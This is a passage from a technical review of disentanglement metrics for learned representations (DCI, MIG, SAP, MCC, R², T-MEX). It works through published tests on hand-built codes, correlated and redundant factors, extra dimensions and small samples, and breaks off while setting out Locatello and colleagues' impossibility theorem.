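If the same 20% came from a single other factor, the score would be 0.79. So DCI penalises ten small leaks more than one large leak, although the large one would probably be worse for someone trying to control a single factor.

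SAP's score of 0.32 is a clearer failure. A factor between −1 and 1 can be recovered exactly from its 15th power, but the linear $R^2$ between the two is only 93/289, or about 0.32. MIG avoids this problem because mutual information does not depend on the shape of the relationship. However, the proof that MIG passes assumes exact mutual information, which in practice people estimate with bins. The proof also covers only compactness.

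Another example from Sepliarskaia and colleagues shows that two metrics can disagree widely even when neither formula fails. One dimension carries information $a$ about factor 1, another carries $a$ about factor 2, and a third carries $b$ about each. If each factor has an entropy of 1, MIG is $|a-b|$ and DCI disentanglement is $a/(a+b)$. For $a=0.1$ and $b=0.01$, MIG is 0.09 and DCI is 0.91. If $b$ rises to 0.9, MIG rises to 0.8 and DCI falls to 0.1.

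These examples show that the metrics can fail, but not that they often fail on trained models. Sepliarskaia and colleagues also compared trained models on dSprites and Cars3D and found strong correlations between all the metrics, though Locatello and colleagues called the agreement on Cars3D mild.

### Changing one property at a time

Carbonneau and colleagues tested how scores behave between the extremes, which a pass-or-fail test can't show. They started from a perfect representation and worsened one property in small steps. Most of their tests used eight independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 20,000 samples and 100 repetitions. For metrics that need discrete factors, they divided the values into ten bins.

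To reduce explicitness alone, they replaced each factor gradually with random noise $n$:

$$z=(1-\alpha)f+\alpha n$$

Each dimension still relates to one factor, so modularity and compactness should stay high while explicitness falls. The noise's share of the variance grows faster than $\alpha$. The factor accounts for only 31% of the variance in its dimension at $\alpha=0.6$, and 6% at $\alpha=0.8$. *Interprétation d’espaces de représentation* (Boilard, 2022), a master's thesis by one of the study's co-authors, reports that DCI's modularity and compactness scores with random forests are both about 0.8 at the first of these noise levels and 0.65 at the second. BetaVAE and FactorVAE also resisted noise well. The metrics that use mutual information dropped at much lower noise levels, because noise moves values into neighbouring bins. A low MIG score can therefore result from noise, even if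 a single dimension holds all the information about a factor.

With pure noise, every score should be close to 0. DCI with lasso still gave more than 0.3 for modularity and compactness, because the few weights that lasso leaves reflect chance correlations, which look like clean links between factors and dimensions. The Modularity score was also too high, because it ignores how small the entries are. IRS gave the perfect representation a score below 1. Images in the same bin have slightly different factor values, and IRS counts the resulting movement as interference from other factors.

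The next test mixed neighbouring factors, with $z_j=(1-\alpha)f_j+\alpha f_{j-1}$ and the last factor mixed into the first dimension. Modularity and compactness should fall steadily as $\alpha$ rises to 0.5. BetaVAE stayed at 1 throughout, since each factor affects its own pair of dimensions and the classifier only has to recognise the pair. Boilard reports that FactorVAE stayed near 100% up to $\alpha=0.4$, where 31% of each dimension's variance comes from the wrong factor. It then dropped to about 50% at $\alpha=0.5$, where each factor affects both of its dimensions equally.

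MIG and SAP reached 0 at $\alpha=0.5$, the same score they would give if every dimension mixed all eight factors. DCI distinguishes these cases. Its formula gives $1-\log_8 2\approx0.67$ when a dimension depends equally on two of the eight factors, and 0 only when it depends equally on all eight. Carbonneau and colleagues count this as an advantage, though 0.67 may look high for a representation in which every dimension is half one factor and half another. They also describe explicitness as perfect throughout, but this is not quite true at $\alpha=0.5$. With eight factors, the mixing at that step loses one combination of them, so a linear model can explain only seven-eighths of each factor's variance.

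To test modularity without compactness, they encoded each factor in several dimensions, always with eight dimensions in total:

| Metric | Angle as sine and cosine | Two copies of each factor | Four copies of each factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE, FactorVAE, Modularity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI disentanglement, random forest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI completeness, random forest | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
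| DCI completeness, lasso | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SAP | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MIG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The perfect modularity scores are correct. MIG's scores of zero are also reasonable as measures of compactness, although they are the same whether a factor has two copies or four. Lasso fails to measure completeness because one copy is enough to predict the factor, so it sets the weights of the other copies to zero.

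SAP's score of 0.6 for sine and cosine depends on an arbitrary choice of which orientation is labelled 0°. For angles spread evenly from 0° to 360°, the linear $R^2$ is 0.61 with the sine and 0 with the cosine, so one dimension appears to hold the factor alone. If the labels started 45° further round the circle, with the same images and encoding, both values would be 0.30 and SAP would be 0.

Some metrics score lower when the relationship between factors and dimensions is curved, even if each dimension holds exactly one factor. Carbonneau and colleagues tested this with increasingly steep tangent curves. These curves always rise, so each factor remains fully recoverable. Scores fell for SAP and the explicitness part of DCI with lasso because both rely on linear regression. Mutual information should not depend on the curve, but its estimate does, because equal-width bins no longer hold equal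 numbers of samples. At the steepest setting, 97% of the values fall into the middle two of ten bins, which leaves the binned dimension with an entropy of about 1.2 bits. The estimated mutual information cannot exceed that entropy. MIG divides it by the factor's entropy, which is 3.3 bits for ten equally likely values, so a perfect encoding can score at most about 0.37.

Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, repeated this test with six factors. They found that MIG stayed reliable much longer with an estimator that uses distances between neighbouring samples instead of bins. MIG's poor result is therefore largely due to the estimator, and a user can reduce the problem without changing the metric's definition.

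Finally, Carbonneau and colleagues kept the perfect eight-factor representation but gave the metrics the values of only some of the factors. This imitates real data, in which people rarely know or label everything that varies. The score should stay the same because the representation does not change. Most metrics passed, but IRS, Modularity and MIG-sup did not. IRS assumes that a dimension stays constant once all the known factors are fixed, but a dimension that encodes an unlabelled factor can still vary. Modularity and this implementation of MIG-sup included the dimensions of unlabelled factors in their averages.

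Julka and colleagues also tested all eight combinations of high and low modularity, compactness and explicitness. The four cases with high explicitness separate the metrics clearly:

| Metric | Neither modular nor compact | Compact only | Modular only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modularity | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
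| DCI completeness | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| SAP | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| MIG | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

MIG and SAP score the compact representation higher than the modular one, as measures of compactness should. The compact-only representation's middling scores in the top three rows are harder to justify, because those three metrics are supposed to measure modularity, which it lacks. FactorVAE's 0.55 is less of a concern, since guessing between two factors already gives 0.5.

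When Julka and colleagues removed some of the information from the modular and compact representation, MIG fell from 0.99 to 0.45. DCI disentanglement and completeness stayed at 0.99, while DCI informativeness fell from 1.00 to 0.44. A user who saw only the MIG score could not tell whether the representation had lost information or compactness.

### Turning a definition into a metric

Instead of proposing a formula and then looking for failures, Zhang and Sugiyama start from a logical definition and convert it into a metric piece by piece. They call a representation modular if functions $m_1,m_2,\dots$ exist such that, for all factor values, $z_1=m_1(f_1)$, $z_2=m_2(f_2)$ and so on. Each $z_i$ can be a single latent dimension or a group of them. The conversion replaces each part of this statement with an operation on numbers:

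| In the definition | In the metric |
|---|---|
| two things are equal | a distance that is 0 only if they are equal |
| "and" | addition |
| "for all" | a maximum, sum, mean or mean square |
| "there exists" | the smallest value that any choice can achieve |
| "if … then" | subtraction, with negative results set to 0 |

For modularity, this gives the distance from the representation to the nearest modular one. If the user measures distance by mean squared error, the best choice for $m_i$ is the average of $z_i$ over samples with the same value of $f_i$. The distance is then the variance of $z_i$ around these averages, summed over the factors.

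In one of their examples, two factors can each be 0 or 1:

| $(f_1,f_2)$ | $(z_1,z_2)$ | Nearest modular representation |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 4) |
| (0, 1) | (3, 4) | (2, 6) |
| (1, 0) | (5, 6) | (6, 4) |
| (1, 1) | (7, 8) | (6, 6) |

When $f_1$ is 0, $z_1$ is 1 or 3, so its average is 2 and its variance is 1. The variance is also 1 when $f_1$ is 1. For $z_2$, the variance is 4 at both values of $f_2$. The total distance is $1+4=5$. Zhang and Sugiyama convert this to the usual scale, where 1 is a perfect score, by taking $e^{-5}$, which is about 0.007.

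They prove that a representation with a perfect score always satisfies the definition. The reverse also holds if the definition contains no "if … then". The definition of modularity contains none, so a representation gets a perfect modularity score exactly when it is modular. Their definition of informativeness does contain one: if two latent vectors are equal, their factors must be equal. The metric derived from it penalises pairs of samples whose latent vectors are closer together than their factors. Dividing every factor by 100 loses no information, but one version of this metric gives the resulting representation a score of only 0.18.

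Zhang and Sugiyama tested their metrics and several older ones on ten hand-built representations in which each of three factors takes 11 values from 0 to 1. The table shows six of them. The constant representation, in which every latent vector is the same, counts as modular because it mixes no factors. The last two columns show two versions of the new modularity metric, one using variance and the other using the largest distance between two samples to measure the remaining spread.

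| Case | Modular by their definition | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | MIG | DCI disentanglement | New, variance | New, largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nonlinear mixture | no | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| rotation | no | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| factors in a different order | no | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| extra copy of one factor, with its sign reversed | yes | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
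| constant | yes | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| random | no | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.05 |

BetaVAE gives the rotated representation 0.96, which confirms that this metric can miss mixing. FactorVAE gives it 0.34, but this is weak evidence about the version of the metric that most papers use, because the low score probably comes from the implementation. The standard FactorVAE metric assigns each dimension to a factor by majority vote, so changing the order of the factors should not affect the score, yet here it drops to 0.00. That score and the 0.33 for the extra copy are exactly what an implementation would give if it required dimension 1 to match factor 1, dimension 2 to match factor 2, and so on.

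Zhang and Sugiyama's own definition also depends on the order of the factors, because it fixes in advance which part of the vector should hold which factor, though most users would call the reordered representation perfectly disentangled. A VAE has no such assignment, so someone has to choose one before computing the new metrics. Zhang and Sugiyama list this as a limitation.

Their guarantee is also little help in interpreting imperfect scores. The variance version gives 0.96 to the nonlinear mixture and only 0.74 to the reordered representation. Its scores depend on the scale of the latent dimensions too. Dividing both dimensions in the worked example by 100 would raise the score from 0.007 to 0.9995, although they would be just as mixed as before.

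This affects the results for trained models, none of which reached a perfect score. On four image data sets, every VAE, β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE that Zhang and Sugiyama tested scored between 0.91 and 0.97 on the variance version. They conclude that the methods do not differ significantly. But on Shapes3D, DCI disentanglement ranged from 0.35 to 0.69 for the same four models, so the new metric may be insensitive at this level.

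### Choosing and reporting a metric

Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with random forests as the best general choice. It handles curved relationships, does not need bins, gives little weight to irrelevant dimensions, and reports modularity, compactness and explicitness separately. But the forests need careful tuning, because overfitting makes the explicitness score too high and the other two too low. They are also slow and need a fair amount of data. In Zhang and Sugiyama's tests, DCI with boosted trees took about 15 minutes on Cars3D, while MIG took 2.5 seconds.

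Carbonneau and colleagues advise great caution with metrics that hold factors fixed, such as BetaVAE and FactorVAE. They see more promise in metrics based on mutual information, if researchers can solve the problems with binning and noise. Later papers have proposed repaired metrics. When modularity and compactness conflict, Carbonneau and colleagues prioritize modularity, because a factor such as lighting has several attributes.

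They also recommend reporting scores for each factor, because a model that does moderately well on all of them can have the same average as one that fails completely on one. Metrics with random steps should be run several times on the same representation, and the mean and standard deviation should be reported. All of this advice comes from tests with independent factors. Joshi and colleagues later found systematic errors in DCI and other metrics when the metrics' assumptions about the data or the encoder don't hold.

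Researchers disagree about the right score for a rotated representation, even when the factors are independent. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that rotating a perfect representation leaves the factors independent, so a good metric should find the right axes and still give a high score. The rotated representation is not modular by Zhang and Sugiyama's definition, so it should score below 1. Rotation ruins the representation for someone who wants to change one latent dimension and see one factor change, but it makes almost no difference to someone who will train a linear model on the whole vector.

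## Correlated factors, redundant factors, extra dimensions and small samples

Most of the hand-built tests so far used independent factors, few latent dimensions and thousands of samples. Joshi and colleagues dropped these conditions one at a time to see when a metric goes wrong. They concentrated on DCI disentanglement and two scores missing from Locatello and colleagues' benchmark, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and $R^2$.

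### MCC and R²

MCC starts from the correlation of every factor with every latent dimension, ignoring signs. It pairs each factor with a different dimension so that the total correlation is as large as possible, then averages over the pairs:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac1K\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big|\mathrm{corr}(f_i,z_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

Here $\pi(i)$ is the dimension paired with factor $i$. Pearson's correlation measures how close a relationship is to a straight line. Spearman's uses ranks, so its absolute value equals 1 for any curve that always rises or always falls.

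$R^2$ is the share of a factor's variance that a regression on the representation explains, averaged over factors:

$$R^2_i=1-\frac{\sum(f_i-\hat f_i)^2}{\sum(f_i-\bar f_i)^2}$$

where $\hat f_i$ is the predicted value and $\bar f_i$ the average. The regression is usually linear and uses all the latent dimensions, so it can undo any linear mixing that loses no information. The code $(2a+b,\ a+2b)$ has an $R^2$ of 1 for both factors, although each dimension depends on both. $R^2$ therefore measures explicitness. MCC is stricter because it requires a separate dimension for each factor.

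Both scores come mainly from research on identifiability, which studies when a method is guaranteed to recover the true factors, apart from harmless changes such as a different order or scale. Joshi and colleagues searched major machine-learning venues from 2020 to 2025 for papers on nonlinear independent component analysis, where the goal is to recover the sources of a nonlinear mixture, and causal representation learning, where the factors can influence one another. Of the 62 papers they found, 25 relied on MCC, nine on $R^2$ and two on DCI. None used MIG. Their search terms would miss much of the VAE literature, so these counts don't describe how VAE researchers score their models. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) still uses MCC to check the recovery of single factors, and $R^2$ for factors expected to be recoverable only as a group.

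### Four properties of a trustworthy score

Joshi and colleagues drew factor values at random and computed the codes from them by formula, usually with five factors, 1,000 samples and five repetitions. They wanted a metric to have four properties:

1. If the encoder stays the same, the score does not change with the correlation between factors.
2. The score is 1 if the code holds every factor that can vary freely, and lower if one is missing.
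3. Adding latent dimensions does not change the score if the factors are recovered equally well.
4. A random code scores about 0.

No metric had all four. The table includes T-MEX, which *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposed for causally related factors.

| Metric | Correlation | Redundant factors | Extra dimensions | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
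| MCC, either version | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| $R^2$ | passes | partly | fails | passes |
| DCI disentanglement | partly | partly | fails | partly |
| MIG | fails | fails | fails | partly |
| T-MEX | partly | fails | fails | partly |

$R^2$ does best, but it passes the correlation test partly because it doesn't measure disentanglement. A linearly mixed code and a perfect one both score 1, however correlated the factors are. Joshi and colleagues describe $R^2$ as robust to extra dimensions in their overview but mark it as failing in their table. The table fits their results better, since $R^2$ fell sharply for a code whose extra dimensions were nonlinear mixtures of the factors.

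### Correlation can raise or lower MCC

Suppose $a$ and $b$ each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. A latent dimension $w_1a+w_2b$ then has this correlation with $a$:

$$\frac{w_1+w_2\rho}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2\rho}}$$

For $2a+b$, this is $(2+\rho)/\sqrt{5+4\rho}$. The dimension $a+2b$ has the same correlation with $b$, so this is also the MCC of the pair. The second row shows a different mixture of the same factors:

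| Code | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.9$ | $\rho=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2a+b,\ a+2b)$ | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| $(a+b,\ a-b)$ | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Only the factors change from left to right, not the codes. When $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, $2a+b$ is nearly a multiple of either one, so it correlates strongly with both. The difference $a-b$ removes what the factors share, and what remains correlates only weakly with either.

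Joshi and colleagues state that the MCC of a mixed code approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1 or −1, but they derive this only for a symmetric code in which each dimension gives its own factor a weight of 1 and the other factor a positive weight below 1. More generally, the formula above implies that the MCC of a two-factor code approaches 1 as $\rho$ approaches 1 only if no latent dimension has weights that add up to zero, and as $\rho$ approaches −1 only if no latent dimension has equal weights. The code $(a+b,\ a-b)$ breaks both conditions, and its MCC falls towards 0.5 in either direction.

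The table shows that Yao and colleagues go too far when they say that a linear mixture of causally related factors would score exactly 1. But many mixtures can still score misleadingly high. Joshi and colleagues mixed factors using randomly chosen weights and found MCC scores as high as 0.97. The gap between the scores of mixed and perfect codes narrowed as the correlation grew.

DCI disentanglement separated the two kinds of code better, but it gave almost every mixed code a score near 0. Joshi and colleagues call this a false negative because a linear model could still recover the factors. The low score is correct for someone who wants each dimension to control one factor.

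MIG has the opposite problem to MCC. For perfect codes with at least five factors, it fell from about 0.8 with no correlation to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99, entirely because of the correlation in the data. MIG subtracts the information in the second-best dimension, and a dimension that copies one factor is also informative about any factor correlated with it. If two normally distributed factors have a correlation of 0.99, a dimension that copies one carries 1.96 nats of information about the other.

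### False positives from R², and T-MEX

Researchers also use $R^2$ to check that part of a representation contains nothing about the other factors. This works only if the factors are independent. Yao and colleagues illustrate the problem with five factors related by linear equations and a representation that is supposed to measure only $f_1$. The equations imply that $f_2$ equals $3f_1$ plus three independent noise terms, and $f_3$ equals $4f_1$ plus four such terms, where $f_1$ and each noise term have a variance of 1. A perfect copy of $f_1$ therefore explains $9/12=0.75$ of the variance in $f_2$ and $16/20=0.80$ of the variance in $f_3$, even though it measures neither.

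T-MEX instead asks whether a latent dimension still depends on a factor when all the other factors are known. The calculation has three steps:

1. Write down a table of zeros and ones stating which factors each dimension, or group of dimensions, should depend on.
2. For each entry, run a statistical test of whether the dimension is independent of the factor, given all the other factors. Write 1 if the test rejects independence and 0 otherwise.
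3. Count the entries in which the two tables differ.

A perfect score is 0, and higher scores are worse. For $(2a+b,\ a+2b)$, with one factor expected per dimension, the score should be 2 unless $a$ and $b$ are perfectly correlated. The first dimension still changes with $a$ when $b$ is known, and with $b$ when $a$ is known. The same is true of the second, so each dimension has one unwanted dependence.

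Tests also make mistakes. If each one has a 5% false-alarm rate and never misses a real dependence, a table with two expected zeros produces up to 0.1 errors on average, even for a perfect representation. Yao and colleagues tested three representations on 50 simulated data sets of 4,096 samples each:

| Representation | $R^2$ for $f_1$ | $R^2$ for $f_2$ | $R^2$ for $f_3$ | T-MEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
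| trained for 50,001 steps | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| trained for 51 steps | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| first one with some $f_2$ and $f_3$ added | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.00 |

The first row matches the calculated values of 0.75 and 0.80. In the last row, adding $f_2$ and $f_3$ to the representation lowered its $R^2$ for both, probably because the additions partly cancelled the existing correlation. A user who treated a low $R^2$ for unwanted factors as a good sign would prefer the contaminated representation. T-MEX ranked the three representations correctly. It also tracked the error in a later calculation that used the representation to adjust an estimate of one factor's effect on another.

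Yao and colleagues also tried T-MEX on videos of ants from a randomised experiment on how a treatment affects grooming. They trained 2,400 classifiers to detect grooming and kept those with an accuracy above 80%. They then tested whether each classifier's output was independent of the treatment, given the ants' true behaviour. Classifiers that passed gave less biased estimates of the treatment's effect than those that failed ($p=0.0047$). This is useful evidence from real data, but it concerns supervised classifiers with a single output of interest, not VAEs.

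Each test gives a yes-or-no result, so a tiny leak counts as much as a large one if the sample is big enough to detect it. With a small sample, the test can miss a real leak. T-MEX scores are therefore hard to compare across studies that use different sample sizes or tests. Joshi and colleagues' implementation returned no score for very small samples.

If the factors can be set by hand, a simpler remedy is to score the model on data where they are independent. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, did this for one method. Their system was a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. For another method, they kept the factors correlated, so they did not expect $R^2$ to be near zero for factors the representation should leave out.

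A third method, scored with MCC, reached 0.891 on simulated images but only 0.285 on real photographs with the same factor settings. The factors were equally correlated in both cases, so correlation can't explain the drop. The 0.891 is harder to interpret, since the representation $(2a+b,\ a+2b)$, which mixes the factors $a$ and $b$ in both dimensions, reaches 0.89 even when they are uncorrelated.

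### Models trained on correlated factors

Codes built by formula can't show which mixtures a VAE would learn. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models on versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D with two correlated factors. Of these, 2,880 were unsupervised and used the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues. In one version of Shapes3D, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. The researchers sampled pairs of values for the two factors from around a straight line, with probability falling off on either side like a normal curve. A narrower curve gave a stronger correlation, and at the strongest setting its standard deviation was 0.2 times the factors' range.

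They also proved that a VAE's objective can work against disentanglement on such data. The usual prior treats the latent dimensions as independent, so a model with one dimension for size and another for angle would generate every combination of the two. Some of those combinations are rare or absent in the data, and generating them would lower the model's likelihood. Under the proof's assumptions, only an entangled model can reach the best possible likelihood.

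Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove that dependent factors can still be recovered without labels if, among other conditions, each factor changes the observation in a direction perpendicular to the effects of the others and every combination of values is possible. Their proof does not fix an independent prior.

The trained models did entangle the correlated factors. Träuble and colleagues measured this by how strongly two factors were linked through shared latent dimensions, using the threshold method that Locatello and colleagues had applied to tree importances. Averages over 180 models per setting were:

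| Data set | Correlated pair, strongest correlation | Same pair, no correlation | Typical other pair, strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, size and angle | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two arm joints | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and much smaller on the other two. In Shapes3D models trained with strongly correlated size and angle, one latent dimension typically followed the line along which the two factors rose together, and another moved across that line. This resembles $(a+b,\ a-b)$, whose MCC falls as the correlation grows. The mixture that produces the worst false positives may therefore be less common in VAEs than the simulations suggest, though Träuble and colleagues did not compute MCC.

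The standard metrics mostly failed to detect this entanglement. Träuble and colleagues found no clear trend with correlation strength in BetaVAE, FactorVAE, MIG, SAP or DCI disentanglement scores, whether they evaluated the models on correlated or uncorrelated data. When they scored only the two correlated factors, DCI showed the entanglement, but the other metrics showed a weak trend or none.

Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose a code for the six factors of Shapes3D is perfect except that two dimensions each depend equally on size and angle. These two score $1-\log_6 2\approx0.61$ on DCI disentanglement and the other four score 1, so the average is 0.87. The score for size and angle alone is 0. Differences between seeds can easily hide a drop from 1 to 0.87 but not a drop to 0, so anyone who suspects that two factors are correlated should score that pair separately.

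A few labels can partly remove the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues used linear regression to replace the two entangled dimensions with predictions of the two factors. This lowered the Shapes3D entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labelled images, and only to 0.15 with 10,000. Training on pairs of images that differ in one factor worked better and often gave a perfect DCI score.

### Factors that follow from other factors

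Unlike correlated factors, redundant factors cannot vary separately. In Joshi and colleagues' circuit, temperature determines resistance, and voltage is current times resistance, so a code that holds only temperature and current loses no information. A metric that tests for all four factors may still count resistance and voltage as missing.

Joshi and colleagues tested this by dropping dimensions from a perfect code for ten factors. Their version of MCC averages only over factors that have a matching dimension, so it stayed at 1 even when the code held only one of the ten factors. An implementation that counted unmatched factors as zero would give 0.1. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, uses the formula given earlier, which needs at least as many dimensions as factors.

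With independent factors, $R^2$ fell in proportion to the number of factors dropped, as it should. When one factor was the cube of another, dropping the cube barely lowered $R^2$, because the regression could predict it from the remaining factor. But when a factor depended on two others together, as voltage does, $R^2$ fell as if information had been lost.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current metric detects redundancy involving several factors. Whether $R^2$ detects it depends on the regression and the range of the data. If current and resistance are independent and vary around zero, a linear regression explains none of the variance in their product, though a flexible regression with enough data could learn it. If each varies by 10% around a positive average, as in many real circuits, the product is nearly linear in both and a linear regression explains 99.5% of its variance.

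Their account of DCI is inconsistent. They prove that DCI disentanglement approaches 1 for a code that has lost factors, because no dimension is important for predicting a missing factor. But they also describe a plot in which the score falls steadily as factors are lost. Both can happen, depending on how the importances are calculated. Regression weights for a missing factor are close to zero, so it has almost no effect on the score, whereas tree importances still add up to 1. If a perfect code for ten factors loses five, and the tree importances for the lost factors are spread evenly over the remaining dimensions, the score falls to 0.35.

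Redundancy can also lower the DCI score of a code that holds every factor. If temperature and resistance each have their own dimension, trees can predict either factor from either dimension, so they may split the importance between the two dimensions. With an even split, the score is 0.83 for five factors and rises to 0.98 for 20 because the affected pair has less weight. Joshi and colleagues also saw a drop in the score that shrank with more factors but persisted with more samples.

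T-MEX fails for a different reason. Voltage cannot vary once current and resistance are known, so T-MEX cannot test whether a dimension depends on voltage.

### More latent dimensions than factors

People rarely know how many factors their data have, so they often give a model more latent dimensions than it needs. With twice as many dimensions as factors, all the main metrics still separated mixed codes from disentangled ones in Joshi and colleagues' tests. Larger codes caused two kinds of error:

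| Code | Metric | Fewer dimensions | More dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| every dimension mixes the factors linearly | DCI disentanglement | about 0.42 (1.5 per factor) | about 0.80 (10 per factor) |
| each factor has its own group of nonlinear dimensions | MCC | about 0.85 (2 per factor) | about 0.65 (10 per factor) |

The first row is a false positive. Joshi and colleagues don't fully explain it, but chance alignment probably contributes. Suppose there are five independent factors and each dimension mixes them in a random direction. With seven dimensions, the one closest to a given factor typically has a correlation of about 0.7 with it. With 50, the correlation is about 0.9. The model that predicts the factors can rely on these few dimensions, and DCI gives the rest little weight. The score then reflects the best-aligned dimensions more than the whole code. The same selection raises MCC.

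In the second row, a separate group of dimensions encodes each factor. A group of two contains a sine and a cosine of the factor, and larger groups divide the factor's range into intervals. No dimension mixes factors, and DCI disentanglement stays near 1. MCC falls because it matches only one dimension to each factor, and each dimension carries less information about the factor as the group grows. Whether that drop is an error depends on whether the user wants a compact representation, with one dimension per factor.

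*CausalVerse* adjusts MCC for extra dimensions by keeping only those that best match the factors. This makes the calculation possible when the number of factors is unknown, but it does not correct the upward bias, which comes from choosing the best matches from a larger set.

### How high a random code can score

The same selection effect gives a meaningless code an MCC above zero. Suppose the latent dimensions are pure noise. In $n$ samples, the correlation between a factor and any one dimension averages 0, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$. But MCC looks for the best match among $m$ dimensions. The chance that a standard normal variable exceeds a large value $t$ is roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$, so the largest of $m$ such values lies near the point where $m\,e^{-t^2/2}=1$. This gives $t=\sqrt{2\log m}$, and the best correlation is about

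$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{n}}$$

with the natural logarithm. If there are many more dimensions than factors, nearly every factor can have a partner this good, so the average over factors is about the same.

| Latent dimensions $m$ | Samples $n$ | $m/n$ | Approximate MCC of a random code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
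| 4,096 | 400 | 10 | 0.20 |

In Joshi and colleagues' formula, this inflation depends mostly on the number of samples, because the number of dimensions enters only through its logarithm. The formula therefore does not support their claims that the ratio $m/n$ governs the inflation and that MCC is unreliable when the ratio is above about 0.1. The second and third rows have the same ratio, but one score is more than five times the other. From the fourth row to the last, the ratio rises about 80-fold, but the score rises only from 0.13 to 0.20.

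Their most striking figure, an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise at $m/n=0.5$, does not fit the formula either. They list a predicted value of 0.48 beside it, which corresponds to 10 dimensions and 20 samples, and attribute the gap to the approximation being loose in small samples. But with 20 samples, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the best of ten averages only a little over 0.4, so something else must have raised the score. They may have computed MCC on a held-out fifth of the data, as they did for DCI and $R^2$. With only four samples, a random code of this size would score about 0.83.

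The problem is therefore real, but much smaller at commonly used sizes than one would expect from the 0.83. It barely affects a VAE with ten latent dimensions and 10,000 labelled images. With 100 images, an MCC of 0.3 would be weak evidence that the model had learned anything.

MCC is more stable than DCI in small samples, but a random code with five dimensions and 50 samples would still score about 0.25 on MCC. $R^2$ stayed near 0 for random codes because it was measured on samples the regression was not trained on. DCI disentanglement rose moderately when there were few samples because some useless dimensions looked important by chance.

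Joshi and colleagues worry most about sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite the internal activity of another model, often a language model, as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers may have thousands of features and only a few hundred labelled examples, so extra dimensions and small samples occur together. Joshi and colleagues warn that a factor spread over several features could score too low on MCC, and that linearly mixed features could score too high on DCI. They tested only codes built by formula, with at most 200 dimensions, so they did not measure how large these errors are for real sparse autoencoders. The formula for chance matches alone gives 0.20 with 4,096 features and 400 examples, and only 0.24 with 16 times as many features.

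### A checklist for choosing a score

Joshi and colleagues turn their results into a checklist. Before scoring, a user should compare the number of dimensions with the number of samples, find out whether the factors are correlated, and score a random code of the same size. The choice of metric then depends on the setting:

| Setting | Advice |
|---|---|
| independent factors, one dimension each | MCC, DCI disentanglement or $R^2$ |
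| correlated factors | prefer $R^2$ |
| more dimensions than factors | several metrics, plus a comparison code without extra dimensions |
| one factor determined by several others | no pairwise metric is enough |

The random code is the most useful item because it replaces the doubtful $m/n$ rule with a direct measurement. Joshi and colleagues also allow a constant code as the baseline, but its correlations are undefined, so it can't be used for MCC. Another option is to shuffle the latent vectors so that each is paired with the wrong image. This keeps the distribution of the real representation and removes only its connection with the factors.

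The advice on correlated factors suits someone who only needs to recover the factors with a linear model. $R^2$ cannot show whether each dimension holds a single factor. To check this, a user could score the VAE on independently sampled factors where possible, or compute DCI on the correlated pair alone.

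## Scoring models without factor labels

Someone with unlabelled data can compute a score only from the images and the trained models. Such a score might use a model's reconstructions, its latent vectors, or its similarity to other models trained on the same images. A theorem by Locatello and colleagues limits what any of these can show.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns two or more independent, continuous factors. It states that there are infinitely many ways to convert them into a new set of factors that has exactly the same distribution, while almost everywhere each new factor depends on all the old ones. The proof constructs the new factors in four steps:

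1. Replace each factor's value with its quantile, the share of values at or below it. The quantiles are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each quantile into the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the resulting vector so that every coordinate contributes to every other. Independent standard normal coordinates stay independent and standard normal under any rotation.
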